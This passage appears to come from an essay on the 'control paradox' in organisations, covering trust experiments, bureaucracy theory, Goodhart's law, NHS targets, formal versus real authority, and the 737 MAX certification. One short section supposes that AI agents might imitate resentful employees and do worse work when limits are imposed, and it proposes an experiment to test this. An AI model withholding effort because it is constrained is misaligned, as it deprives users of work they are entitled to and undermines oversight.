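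The researchers estimated how much each influence contributed to the difference between the groups. Greater generosity within a group, which leaves more to withdraw, increased the loss from control there by 0.26 points per delegate. Disappointed trust added 0.59, and hostility towards outsiders subtracted 0.52. The total is 0.33, close to the observed difference of 0.28, which was too small to rule out chance.

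The part about disappointment suggests that a principal should announce controls before the work begins, because a clerk who has known since his first day that someone reads his letters won't expect to be trusted and then be disappointed. The experiment supports this only indirectly. The researchers measured delegates' expectations but did not assign them at random, and people who expect trust may differ in other ways from people who don't.

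### Outside the laboratory

These experiments isolate resentment well, but they leave out much of what happens at work. The participants don't know each other and can't be dismissed. They give money, and the principal sees exactly how much. A manager can count a clerk's letters but may not notice for months that they have become less helpful, so resentment could harm her more than it harms a principal in the game. On the other hand, the experiments end within about an hour, and a clerk who resents a new rule in January may have forgotten about it by March.

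Control is also too common to be usually self-defeating, unless employers are very slow to learn. Kessler and Leider cite figures showing that the number of supervisors per employee rose in many developed countries between 1960 and 1995. In a 2010 European survey that Burdin and colleagues analysed, 42 per cent of employees without supervisory duties said their pace of work depended on the direct control of their boss. But firms keep bad habits, and a manager may value control for its own sake, so its widespread use is only modest evidence that it works. That use fits the finding that control works where people would otherwise do very little.

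Research on pay is relevant because some psychologists believe that rewards, like controls, can weaken a person's own motivation. Cala, Havranek and colleagues, in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, collected 1,568 estimates from economics and corrected them for journals' tendency to publish striking results. After this correction, financial incentives had zero or tiny effects on performance in field experiments. This gives little support to the idea that bonuses typically cause large gains or losses in performance. But a bonus is not a restriction, so the finding may not apply to control. An average near zero could also hide opposite reactions, like those of the delegates in Burdin and colleagues' replication.

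Control can also affect delegates in ways other than causing resentment. Close supervision in factories and offices can lead people to hide what they do, and a delegate who feels no resentment may still stop looking for better ideas if he expects his boss to overrule them.

### Would a machine hold back?

Control reduces a delegate's effort in this way only if he cares what the principal thinks of him. An autopilot does not fly worse because the pilot watches it, and a payroll program does not underpay anyone because it was audited. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that limits on a machine will make it perform worse. If the machine does not react to being controlled, a principal who imposes a minimum on it gets the benefit without the drop in effort.

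It is less clear whether the same applies to AI agents. They learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of resentful employees, so an agent might imitate such behaviour without feeling anything. That would need its own evidence. For example, researchers could give an agent the same task and the same limit many times, tell it in half of the trials that its user had imposed the limit out of distrust and in the other half that the limit applied to everyone, and compare the quality of the work.

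## How do rules and targets hide the work from the people in charge?

A manager who can't watch all her clerks' work can write a rule about how to do it or set a target for the result. She then only has to check whether the clerks followed the rule or reached the target. But they may neglect whatever the rule or target leaves out, and her checks won't show it.

Suppose the manager stops signing letters and instead requires clerks to answer every customer within two days. After a month, 98 per cent of customers get an answer in time. Some answers settle the matter, but others only thank the customer for writing and promise to look into it, because a clerk with a hard case and an hour left had no time for more. The monthly report counts both kinds as answers.

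### When the rule becomes the goal

The German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy, in which trained officials apply written rules, as a precise and efficient way to organise work. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, asked what the same rules prevent officials from doing. His essay, first published in 1940, describes most of a loop:

1. The people in charge want officials to act reliably, so they insist on strict obedience to rules.
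2. Officials build their careers on obedience and come to value the rules for their own sake. Merton calls this the displacement of goals.
3. They apply a rule to a case that its writers did not foresee, and the result defeats the rule's purpose.
4. Members of the public complain. The officials defend themselves by pointing to the rule, and the people in charge ask for even more reliable conduct.

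The last step, which closes the loop, comes mostly from James March and Herbert Simon, who redrew Merton's argument as a diagram in their book *Organizations* (1958).

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had applied in 1927 for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau ruled that the expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on an American ship to a place that Americans had claimed. The rule was presumably meant to select people with real ties to the country, but an inspector checking whether officials had followed it would have found nothing wrong.

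One absurd decision does not show that the rule did harm overall, since it may have settled thousands of ordinary cases well. Merton says that the same features that make a bureaucracy efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

He also describes officials who hide the work on purpose. If a newly elected superior seems not to recognise their status, they may withhold detailed information and let him make mistakes he will be blamed for. If he tries to dominate them completely, they may bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. They are using his wish to decide everything against him, whereas the manager with 120 letters a day created her own pile by accident.

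### Learning the least one can do

People can also learn from a rule how little they can do without getting into trouble. Suppose eight packers in a warehouse each pack 65 boxes a day and two pack only 40. The owner then requires everyone to pack at least 50. The two slow packers now add 20 boxes a day between them, but each fast packer who decides that 50 must be enough packs 15 fewer, so total output falls if even two of the eight slow down to 50. Unlike Falk and Kosfeld's delegates, the packers may do this without resenting anything, because they have learned from the rule that the owner will accept 50.

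The sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied how such rules arise at an American gypsum plant from 1948 to 1951, and published the results in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954). March and Simon drew his argument as a loop too:

1. Managers want more control and write general rules.
2. The rules ease friction, because a foreman can point to the rule instead of giving a personal order. They also show workers the minimum.
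3. Workers who don't care much about the job do the minimum, and output falls short of what the managers wanted.
4. The managers have foremen watch more closely.
5. Close watching brings back the friction, and the managers write more rules to ease it.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of a 1964 book, Crozier summarises Gouldner as saying that impersonal rules reduce the tensions of close supervision but reinforce the low motivation that made close supervision necessary.

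*The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982) retells the story of the plant, which fits the loop fairly well. The manager, known as Old Doug, was lenient, and the workers were loyal in return. After he died in 1948, his successor, Peel, introduced new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision, and stopped letting injured workers recover in the sample room. The workers lost their motivation to obey and put in less effort. They went on strike two years after Gouldner's team arrived, by which time another manager had replaced Peel.

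Burawoy doubts that the new managers and their rules were the root cause of the trouble. Shortly before Old Doug died, the company had begun to install $1.5 million of machinery, which itself took control away from the workers and intensified their work. Competition had increased after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. The plant had also changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change had threatened the old leniency. The new machines and the market could therefore have produced both the stricter rules and the discontent, much as trouble at the bank's branches brought in the inspectors.

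Not every rule at the plant backfired. Managers and workers had agreed on the safety rules and supported them. Everyone ignored the no-smoking rule except when the safety inspector visited. The underground miners successfully resisted the rule against absenteeism. The results seem to have depended on who wanted the rule and whether anyone could enforce it.

### Rules that leave gaps

In Merton's loop, rules cause trouble and trouble brings more rules. Crozier asks why, in that case, bureaucracies do not get steadily worse until they collapse. The sociologist Philip Selznick had found part of an answer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public development agency. The agency kept its internal divisions in check by giving opponents a share in decisions and spreading a common ideology among its staff.

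Crozier looked for the answer in how people bargain for power. He studied two French public organisations, which he calls the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly, and found four elements that sustained one another.

Detailed rules prescribed everyone's tasks, and competitive examinations and seniority decided promotions, so superiors could neither reward nor punish their subordinates and had little power over them. Decisions that the rules did not settle were made at the top, where nobody could put personal pressure on the person deciding. Each grade of staff then became isolated from the grades above and below it, and workers conformed to their own group. Finally, rules cannot foresee everything, and whoever deals with what they leave uncertain can bargain over it. At the Industrial Monopoly, the main uncertainty was when machines would break down and how long repairs would take.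 Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave these workers power beyond their formal position.

People at the top make decisions about work they do not know first-hand, while the people who know the work have no authority to adapt. When a rule fails, the failure creates pressure to make it "more complete, more precise, and more binding". Each new rule takes discretion away from somebody and gives more power to whoever controls what the rules still leave uncertain. The centre then has another local power to worry about, and the cycle repeats.

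French public employees staged a *grève du zèle*, a strike in which they obeyed every regulation to the letter, and work slowed down or stopped. This suggests that on ordinary days an office depends on people using judgement that the rules do not describe and the managers do not see.

Crozier defines a bureaucratic organisation as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". In the organisations he describes, people notice the error and respond with more of the measure that caused it. This counts against Hirschman's argument that measures which backfire should be rare because people notice and correct them.

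However, the rules also protected every employee from favouritism and the whims of a boss. The staff wanted this protection, which is one reason the rules survived. A rule that treats everyone alike can be worth having even if it slows the work. Crozier's evidence comes from two organisations, and he warns that his model reflects its French origins.

Rules are also so widespread that they must have benefits as well as failures. Adler (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, cites surveys in which 74 per cent of employees worked in establishments with written job descriptions and 80 per cent in ones with manuals of rules and procedures. Some research finds that formal rules stifle people, while other research finds that rules guide people and make clear who is responsible for what. A new nurse, for example, is probably glad to have a written procedure for a blood transfusion.

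### Downs's laws

The economist Anthony Downs tried to state the limits of control as general laws. Three of those in Downs (1967), *Inside Bureaucracy*, bear on the control paradox:

- Diminishing control: the larger an organisation becomes, the weaker the control that people at the top have over its actions.
- Counter-control: the harder superiors try to control their subordinates, the harder the subordinates try to evade or counteract that control.
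- Control duplication: any attempt to control one large organisation tends to generate another.

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) contains an early version of the last law. Its examples are the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office, which the United States set up to supervise its other agencies' finances.

Downs's "laws" are hypotheses that he derived from a model in which officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, information takes resources to gather and nobody can attend to everything. In the 1964 paper, he gave a few illustrations but no data, and compared the laws to Parkinson's law, the joke that work expands to fill the time available. They are plausible, but he did not estimate how large any of the effects are.

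Counter-control amounts to a control paradox only if workers hide more from the manager than the new control reveals. Suppose a new inspection finds 50 errors a month that nobody would have reported, and the clerks respond by hiding 20 that they used to admit. The manager now knows about 30 more errors than before, even though the clerks are evading her as Downs predicts.

Organisations seldom grow in order to keep control, so diminishing control isn't a paradox either. Diminishing control can even accompany a gain in total power. A minister who effectively directs a fifth of the work of 10,000 officials directs the equivalent of 2,000 people's work, while the head of a small office who directs nine-tenths of the work of 100 officials directs the equivalent of only 90 people's. Duplication costs money, and the new supervisors need supervision, but the original agency may still be under better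 control. Downs himself thought extensive rules were a rational response to the problems of running a large organisation. He also argued that officials distort what they pass up and down the hierarchy, which matters most when a distant superior insists on making the decisions.

### Goodhart's law

A target gives people a number to reach instead of instructions about how to work. The usual problem with targets is that once people use a measure to control others, those others change what it measures. This is known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point about monetary policy in 1975. Governments had noticed a stable relationship between the amount of money in circulation and the rest of the economy, and hoped to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money. Goodhart observed that such a relationship tends to break down once a government relies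 on it for control. For instance, if a limit covers one kind of deposit, banks can offer customers another kind.

The same thing happens with the manager's two-day rule. Before she made it, clerks had no reason to send empty replies, so a quick answer usually meant the clerk had solved the problem, and the average time to answer was a fair guide to how well the clerks were working. Afterwards, clerks could lower the average by solving problems faster or by sending empty replies, and sending empty replies was easier.

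Let the reported result be M = G + E, where G is the real quality of the work and E is whatever raises M without improving the work. As long as E stays near zero, M is a good measure of G. But a target rewards any increase in M. Delegates will raise G if that is the easiest way to reach the target, or if they care about the work, and otherwise they will raise E. Often they raise both, and then the work does improve, but by less than the increase in M.

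A correlation can also break down when control works well, as it did in Kennaway's simulation. So a broken correlation alone doesn't show that anyone has cheated, and finding out requires looking at the work itself.

### Targets in the English health service

Tony Blair's government introduced an extensive system of targets for British public services in 1998. In *Gaming in targetworld*, the political scientist Christopher Hood (2006) found in it all three classic evasions familiar from Soviet planning. In a ratchet effect, managers hold back this year because a good result would bring a harder target next year. In a threshold effect, people have no reason to exceed the target, and those already above it can relax. In output distortion, people meet the target by neglecting work that it doesn't cover, or they manipulate the number.

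Health was the clearest case. From 2001 to 2005 the government gave every hospital and ambulance organisation in England an annual rating of zero to three stars. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe this as naming and shaming. A small number of key targets largely determined the rating, and a chief executive could lose their job over a bad one. In a longer article from the same year, *What's Measured Is What Matters*, they call the system a combination of targets and "an element of terror". They argue that it rested on two assumptions: that the part of the work the government measured could stand for the whole, and that problems of measurement and gaming did not matter.

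One target required ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. An invented service with 1,000 such calls a month shows what the percentage can hide:

| What the service does | Calls counted | Reached in eight minutes | Reported result | Patients reached sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 0 |
| Moves ambulances nearer to busy districts | 1,000 | 760 | 76% | at least 60 |
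| Records 60 slightly late arrivals as on time | 1,000 | 760 | 76% | 0 |
| Reclassifies 80 late calls as less urgent | 920 | 700 | 76% | 0 |

A minister who sees only the reported result can't tell the last three rows apart, though only one is honest. Inspectors found that some real services had altered response times to bring them under eight minutes, and services differed widely in which calls they counted as life-threatening and when they started timing them. The threshold also meant that once an ambulance was nine minutes away, its service gained nothing in the ratings by arriving in ten minutes instead of twenty.

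Managers at the Bristol Eye Hospital met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A doctor in charge there told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their vision over two years as a result. The figures sent to the government showed the shorter wait for new patients but did not cover follow-ups.

But waits did also get shorter. In 2000 a patient in England could wait up to 18 months for a planned operation. The government promised to cut the maximum to six months by the end of 2005, and hospitals very largely met that target. The journalist Nicholas Timmins wrote that there was "no doubt" that the approach had worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily". LSE quotes him in an account of the influence of research by Gwyn Bevan, who worked there,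 so it had a reason to choose a favourable judgement.

Better evidence comes from Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt England's ratings and sanctions. In 2008 the economist Carol Propper and her colleagues found that long waits had become less common in England relative to Scotland. Health spending was rising quickly in both countries, so extra money does not easily explain the difference. Hospitals can delete a name from a list, but they would find it hard to hide many thousands of patients still waiting a year later for a new hip.

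The targets therefore seem to have given the government more control over how long patients waited, but made its figures less trustworthy. Bevan and Hood compare the system with the Soviet economy, which succeeded at first and then collapsed, as a warning about what may happen as people learn to game a system. But the English ratings lasted only five years, too short a time to show whether they would have gone the same way.

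### Checking the checks

A government that distrusts its figures can send auditors. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often end up checking an organisation's system of control instead of its work. He had watched auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where quality is much harder to verify than a bank balance.

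Suppose a company runs 500 restaurants, each of which must keep its refrigerator below five degrees. An inspector can't stand beside every refrigerator, so each restaurant writes the temperature in a log twice a day. The company's auditor can't read 365,000 entries a year, so she checks whether each manager has signed the log every week. In a badly run restaurant, a cook fills in the whole week's temperatures on Friday afternoon and the manager signs the log. The auditor finds it complete and signed, so the restaurant passes, even though the milk may be at nine degrees.

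Checking the system is often sensible. If the logs are accurate, the auditor can learn about 500 refrigerators by looking at some signatures, and she can test the logs by arriving unannounced at 20 restaurants with a thermometer. Power is concerned about audits that skip such direct checks. Organisations then learn to produce whatever an auditor can verify, and the clean report reassures people who have no other way to see the work. His argument rests on an interpretation of how auditing developed, and he did not measure how often audited organisations did worse than unaudited ones.

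Hood and Bevan ask in *Governance by Targets and Terror* whether British public services were over-audited, under-audited or both. A service can easily be both. For example, inspectors may visit an ambulance service a dozen times a year to check its procedures without anyone comparing a sample of its recorded arrival times with the times on the emergency calls.

### Evading a rule and losing control

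When delegates evade a rule, the principal may be no worse off than before she made it. The gypsum company's miners kept missing shifts despite the rule, which left the company with about as much control over attendance as it had before. Downs's counter-control also leaves the principal no worse off, as long as the evasion cancels only part of the gain.

Gouldner describes the sequence of events expected in a control paradox, but the new machines and the market may explain those events. Crozier offers the most convincing mechanism, which is that people who must decide everything from a distance cannot know what they are deciding. But the rules he studied were partly meant to protect staff from their superiors, and a rule that weakens superiors on purpose fails the test's first condition. He also had no similar organisation without the rules for comparison.

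Among the cases in the health service, the Bristol Eye Hospital comes closest to the control paradox. The government wanted patients to get timely treatment, but the target led managers to delay follow-up appointments that some patients needed to keep their sight. Without the target, those appointments would probably have gone ahead. But a full comparison would also have to include new patients whose sight the hospital saved by seeing them earlier, and nobody seems to have counted them.

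False figures do most damage when they replace a better source. Suppose a regional health director used to spend two days a month with ambulance crews. She had no statistics, but she knew which districts waited longest and which vehicles kept breaking down. Then a monthly report shows a figure of 76 per cent, and she stops going. If the service reached that figure by moving its ambulances, patients are better off and she has saved two days. But if it altered the records, she has lost her only accurate view of the service, and nothing in the report would prompt her to go back.

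## When does keeping the final say lead to losing it?

A principal who no longer sees the work can still insist on making the final decision. Suppose the owner of a bakery chain decides where each new shop goes, and her regional manager recommends a site. In a town she knows well, she picks the site she likes best, whatever he recommends. In a town she doesn't know, she can only accept his recommendation or open no shop. She has the same right to decide in both towns, but in the second his judgement determines where a shop can open.

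Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced this distinction and showed that a principal who keeps the final say also changes how much effort her delegate puts into gathering information.

### Why the delegate stops looking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a delegate choose among several projects, which look the same until someone investigates. Some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns which project is best with probability E, and the delegate with probability e. Each can raise this probability by working harder, but every additional point takes more effort than the last. The two want slightly different projects. The bakery manager, for instance, may prefer a site near his home.

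Three things can then happen:

- With probability E, the principal knows the projects and picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. It makes no difference what the delegate has found.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the delegate knows. He recommends his favourite and she approves it. It is worth αB to her, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well his choice suits her.
- Otherwise nobody knows, and they do nothing.

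Her expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her own investigation.

The delegate gets b from his own favourite and βb from hers, where β is also at most 1. His expected payoff is Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e), where g(e) is the cost of his effort. The first term doesn't depend on e, because he gets it whether or not he has investigated. A little more investigation therefore gains him only (1 − E)b for each unit of e, and he stops when the next unit would cost as much as it gains:

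(1 − E)b = g′(e)

If E rises, the left side falls. Each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, so he now stops at a lower e. For example, a manager whose boss ignores his recommendation in half of all towns wastes half of his searches, so he searches less. Unlike the hidden cost of control, this effect doesn't depend on resentment.

### A little control can be worse than none

As an invented example, suppose the principal's own choice is worth 1 to her and the delegate's is worth 0.8. Suppose also that his chance of finding a good project is e = 0.8(1 − E), so he would find one 80 per cent of the time if she never overruled him. Her expected value, ignoring the effort of checking, is then E + 0.64(1 − E)².

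| Chance that she knows (E) | Chance that he knows (e) | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

An owner who knows roughly a fifth of the towns has discouraged her manager in all of them, but can do his job in only that fifth. She has to know at least 44 per cent of the towns to do better than by approving everything unseen. Even at 50 per cent she gains only 0.02, and the burden of investigating could easily outweigh that gain.

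The dip occurs only with some sets of numbers. When the delegate's effort falls in a straight line to zero, as it does here, a little control hurts only if he would, when left alone, deliver more than half the value of her own best choice. Here he delivers 0.64. If his favourite were worth only 0.3 to her, he would deliver 0.24, and every increase in checking would help.

The owner can't avoid the dip just by promising not to look, because the manager won't believe her. He knows that once he has searched, she will have a reason to look, since she expects only 0.64 from his recommendation and would get 1 from her own choice. Suppose that investigating reduces her payoff by 1.14E². If each of them does what is best given what the other does, she ends up at E = 0.22, almost exactly the worst point in the table, with a net payoff of about 0.55. If she could bind herself never to look, she would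 get 0.64. If she gave the manager the decision outright, and her favourite was worth 0.8 as much to him as his own, she would get about 0.59.

With these numbers, keeping the final say meets all three conditions for a control paradox. The owner keeps the final say to get the shops she wants, she ends up with less of what she wants, and she would have done better without it.

Keeping the right to overrule the manager can also leave her with less information. Suppose he has a list of promising streets that would make her own search easier. If she knows the town, he gets βb. If she doesn't, he can expect eb from his own search. He therefore shares the list only if β is greater than e, so a capable manager whose taste differs from hers keeps it to himself. In the basic model, a manager who has the final say always gains by sharing the list, because she can then help him but can't overrule him.

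None of this applies to checks for known wrongdoing. When the owner checks whether the manager is taking money from the till, both know in advance what he must not do, and more checking makes him behave better. Aghion and Tirole make this distinction themselves, and their argument concerns work in which the delegate has to discover something.

### The overloaded principal

Suppose the owner now has twelve regional managers instead of one. She still decides on every site, but she can't visit twelve regions, so she approves more recommendations without being able to judge them. She keeps all of her formal authority but loses real authority. Urgency has the same effect because it leaves her less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners who only become involved once a thesis is finished, and who usually have to accept it.

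This loss has a benefit, because each manager knows that the owner will seldom overrule him and so searches harder. In the model, the best-run firm always gives its bosses more subordinates than they can supervise well, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much. If a boss with time to spare promised not to look into her managers' work, they wouldn't believe her, because she would still look whenever she had something to gain by it.

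The manager with 120 letters a day was also overloaded, but it didn't help her. One difference is that Aghion and Tirole's delegate knows how often his principal investigates and compensates when she investigates less, whereas the clerks were relying on a check that no longer took place. Overload seems likely to help a principal if her delegates know they are on their own, and to hurt her if they think somebody is still checking their work.

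A principal can also build a reputation for overruling only on important matters. This takes patience and a long series of decisions, because in any single case she gains by overruling when she knows better.

### Do people give up the final say when it pays?

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned the model into a game, played mostly by students in Zurich. Each pair of players had 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the delegate's, and the rest paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the delegate for that round. Both players then chose an effort between 0 and 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing the face-down cards. Effort cost up to 25 points. They played ten rounds with changing partners.

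Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite option. In two versions of the game, the principal earned 35 from the delegate's favourite, so she lost little by letting him choose. The theory predicted that every principal would delegate, but they did so only 35.5 per cent of the time in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other. In two further versions, the principal earned only 20 from the delegate's favourite, so she should have kept the decision, and principals usually did.

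Where delegating should have raised their earnings, principals who delegated earned more than those who kept authority, by 30 per cent in the first version and 45 per cent in the second. The principals chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers had also asked them how much effort they expected from their delegates. In the second version, 92 per cent of the decisions to keep authority came from principals who, by their own expectations, would have earned more by delegating.

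Delegates worked much harder when they had the final say. In the second version, their effort averaged 65 when they had it and 17 when the principal kept it. Across the four versions, delegates without authority chose to make no effort at all between 29 and 50 per cent of the time, although the first five points of effort cost only 0.06 points. The model does not predict this, because even a delegate who expects his principal to overrule him most of the time should make some effort when it costs almost nothing.

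The experiment gives less support to the idea that a little checking is worse than none. According to the theory, delegates should have raised their effort by six points for every ten-point drop in the effort they expected from the principal, but they raised it by only 1.6. In the bakery example, the dip occurs only if the manager initially cuts his effort by at least 4.5 points for each ten-point rise in the owner's. The true response may be larger than the measured one, because people's stated expectations are imprecise and nobody paid them for accuracy. Still, delegates seem to have cared more about who had the right to decide than about how often the principal would use it.

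It is also doubtful that principals who kept the decision lost control of the result. A rough calculation from the average efforts in the second version puts the value of the chosen card at about 29 points for principals who kept the decision and 28 for those who gave it away. The large difference in earnings came mostly from the cost of effort, which was at least 8 points for the first group and a point or two for the second. The first group spent far too much effort to get about the same result. That would have been a loss of control if they had needed the effort elsewhere, as a busy manager usually does.

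Fehr and colleagues found that principals disliked being overruled, which may be why they kept the final say. Those who delegated, found their own favourite card and then saw the delegate choose his own favourite instead were less likely to delegate again. After a longer game, principals rated this experience 4.6 out of 7, but gave 6.0 to the same outcome when they hadn't known which card was their favourite. In another version, principals who delegated could not search for their favourite card, so they could never be overruled in this way. Principals in that version delegated 67 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent in a similar game where they could search after delegating. The researchers think people want to avoid regretting a decision to delegate.

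Practice helped somewhat. In a 50-round game with a greater reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half. Those who kept control may have been slow to learn, or they may have valued the final say enough to accept lower earnings, in which case keeping it wasn't a mistake.

### What gets lost between the layers

An owner with too many managers to supervise can appoint more people to supervise them. Each supervisor then has fewer people to watch, but there are more layers between the owner and the shops. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that some control is lost at each layer because a subordinate never carries out exactly what his superior intended. The losses multiply with each layer, which limits how large a firm can profitably grow.

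Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, and each layer of management passes on 90 per cent of what the layer above intended. If every manager has ten subordinates, the firm needs 100 managers to supervise the workers, ten to supervise those managers, and one at the top. With these three layers, about 73 per cent of the original intention reaches the workers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the head of the firm wants closer supervision and gives every manager only four subordinates, the firm needs about five layers. It then pays about 334 managers instead of 111, and only 59 per cent of the intention reaches the workers.

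Closer supervision should also improve what happens at each layer, since a manager with four subordinates has two and a half times as long for each of them. To deliver the same 73 per cent through five layers, each layer must pass on about 94 per cent. Closer supervision therefore has to cut the loss at each layer from 10 per cent to about 6 before the head of the firm gains any control, and it has to cut the loss further to pay for the additional managers. If the loss stays above about 6 per cent, the layers she added to keep control have reduced it, which is a control paradox.

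The 90 per cent figure is invented, and real losses need not multiply in this way. A chief executive who talks to shop workers once a week can correct a misunderstanding that three layers of managers have passed on. A simple target such as "no customer waits more than ten minutes" may also reach those workers unchanged when detailed instructions would not. Armies that practise command by intent pass down the purpose of an order for a similar reason.

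Calvo and a co-author found that the result also depends on how managers supervise. The number of layers may limit the size of the firm if employees can tell when someone is checking their work, but it doesn't if they can't tell. This is probably because a worker who knows the inspector comes on Tuesdays can work hard only then, while one who never knows has to work hard all week. If workers can't predict the checks, the firm can check a small share of the work at each layer without losing much.

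Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are more pessimistic. Unlike Williamson, they let the quality of communication between layers change over time, and they used a simulation to support their conjecture that loss of control is inevitable and irreversible. But many large organisations have lasted for generations, and only evidence from them could show that their leaders had lost control for good.

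### The governor's dilemma

Governments often rely on bodies outside their own hierarchy for expertise, credibility or people on the ground that they lack. They need these intermediaries to be competent, but a competent intermediary is hard to control, because the government can't easily judge its work or do without it. Controlling it tightly makes it less competent. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel and their colleagues call this the governor's dilemma, where a governor is anyone who governs through an intermediary.

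People may believe an independent central bank, for example, when it promises low inflation, because it has no election to win. If the finance minister starts dictating interest rates before each election, she gets the rates she wants, but people stop believing the bank's promises, which were much of what made it useful.

*The competence–control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) applies the idea to the European Union, whose member states regulate their common market through the European Commission and many other intermediaries. Rittberger argues that the dilemma is inherent in governing through others.

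In the governor's dilemma, "control" means roughly that the intermediary does as the governor wishes, but effective control also requires the intermediary to be good at the job. Suppose a city hires an independent firm that finds 90 per cent of the dangerous faults in its bridges, but reports only 80 per cent of those it finds because it also works for the builders. The city therefore learns of 72 per cent of the faults. It then replaces the firm with its own clerks, who report everything they find but find only 60 per cent. This is a control paradox, because the city has more obedient inspectors but learns of fewer faults. If the clerks had found 80 per cent, the city would have been right to replace the firm. The dilemma is only a trade-off, and a governor who gives up some expertise for more loyalty may gain effective control.

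### Who certified the 737 MAX?

On 8 March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first model of Boeing's 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 one of these aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 another crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

The aircraft had new flight control software called MCAS. DW reports that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the noses of both aircraft down because a single faulty sensor on each wrongly indicated that the plane was about to stall.

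The FAA had the final say over the design, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do part of the certification work on its behalf. This arrangement is attractive because nobody knows a Boeing aircraft better than the engineers who designed it. But it also creates a severe form of the governor's dilemma, because the intermediaries work for the company that sells the aircraft.

Official inquiries found that the FAA had not understood what it was approving. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that limitations in the process led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models such as the 737, which dated from 1967. The FAA did not fully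 understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reached a similar conclusion in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because the agency knew too little about the system and had only "limited involvement". The panel also found "undue pressures" on Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

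The same gap existed inside Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. So both he and the regulator had formal authority over the software but knew too little about it to exercise real authority.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But the Inspector General and the international panel agree with its central point that the FAA's oversight was too weak.

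### Was it a control paradox?

The FAA gave up some control when it delegated the work to Boeing, presumably to save staff and use Boeing's knowledge, so the delegation itself was not a measure to keep control. The FAA tried to keep control by retaining the final approval and supervising the Boeing employees who acted for it. If those two steps count as the measure, the case meets the first condition of the three-part test.

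The second condition, a fall in effective control, is harder to establish. The inquiries show that the FAA had little effective control over MCAS, but not how much it had over earlier aircraft or would have had under another arrangement.

The case fits the third condition least well, that the FAA would have had more control without the measure or with less of it. If the FAA had given up the final approval as well, Boeing could have put MCAS into service without explaining it to anyone. The inquiries suggest that the FAA needed more control. DW reports that the international panel found the FAA short of staff and expertise, and that it had used outdated procedures and failed to apply its own rules. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the Inspector General found the FAA still struggling with limited engineering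 resources. An agency with too few engineers is like the manager who reads one letter in fifty, and reading fewer would not help her.

Boeing's conduct also explains much of what happened. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors the committee identified. Airline Weekly quotes the committee's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Under any form of supervision, a regulator can lose control because a company deceives it.

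The FAA's approval might still have reduced control in two ways. First, it may have given Boeing a reason to conceal information. The House committee describes a plan inside Boeing to play down MCAS, and a design goal of keeping pilots' additional training to a level that required no simulator. The FAA had to approve the training, so telling it more about MCAS could have led it to require a simulator, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines. Boeing was in a similar position to the bakery manager who keeps his list of streets to himself because the owner might use it to overrule him. But a company that needed no approval would also have had little reason to tell the FAA anything, so this incentive probably made the final say less effective than it should have been, though no worse than having none.

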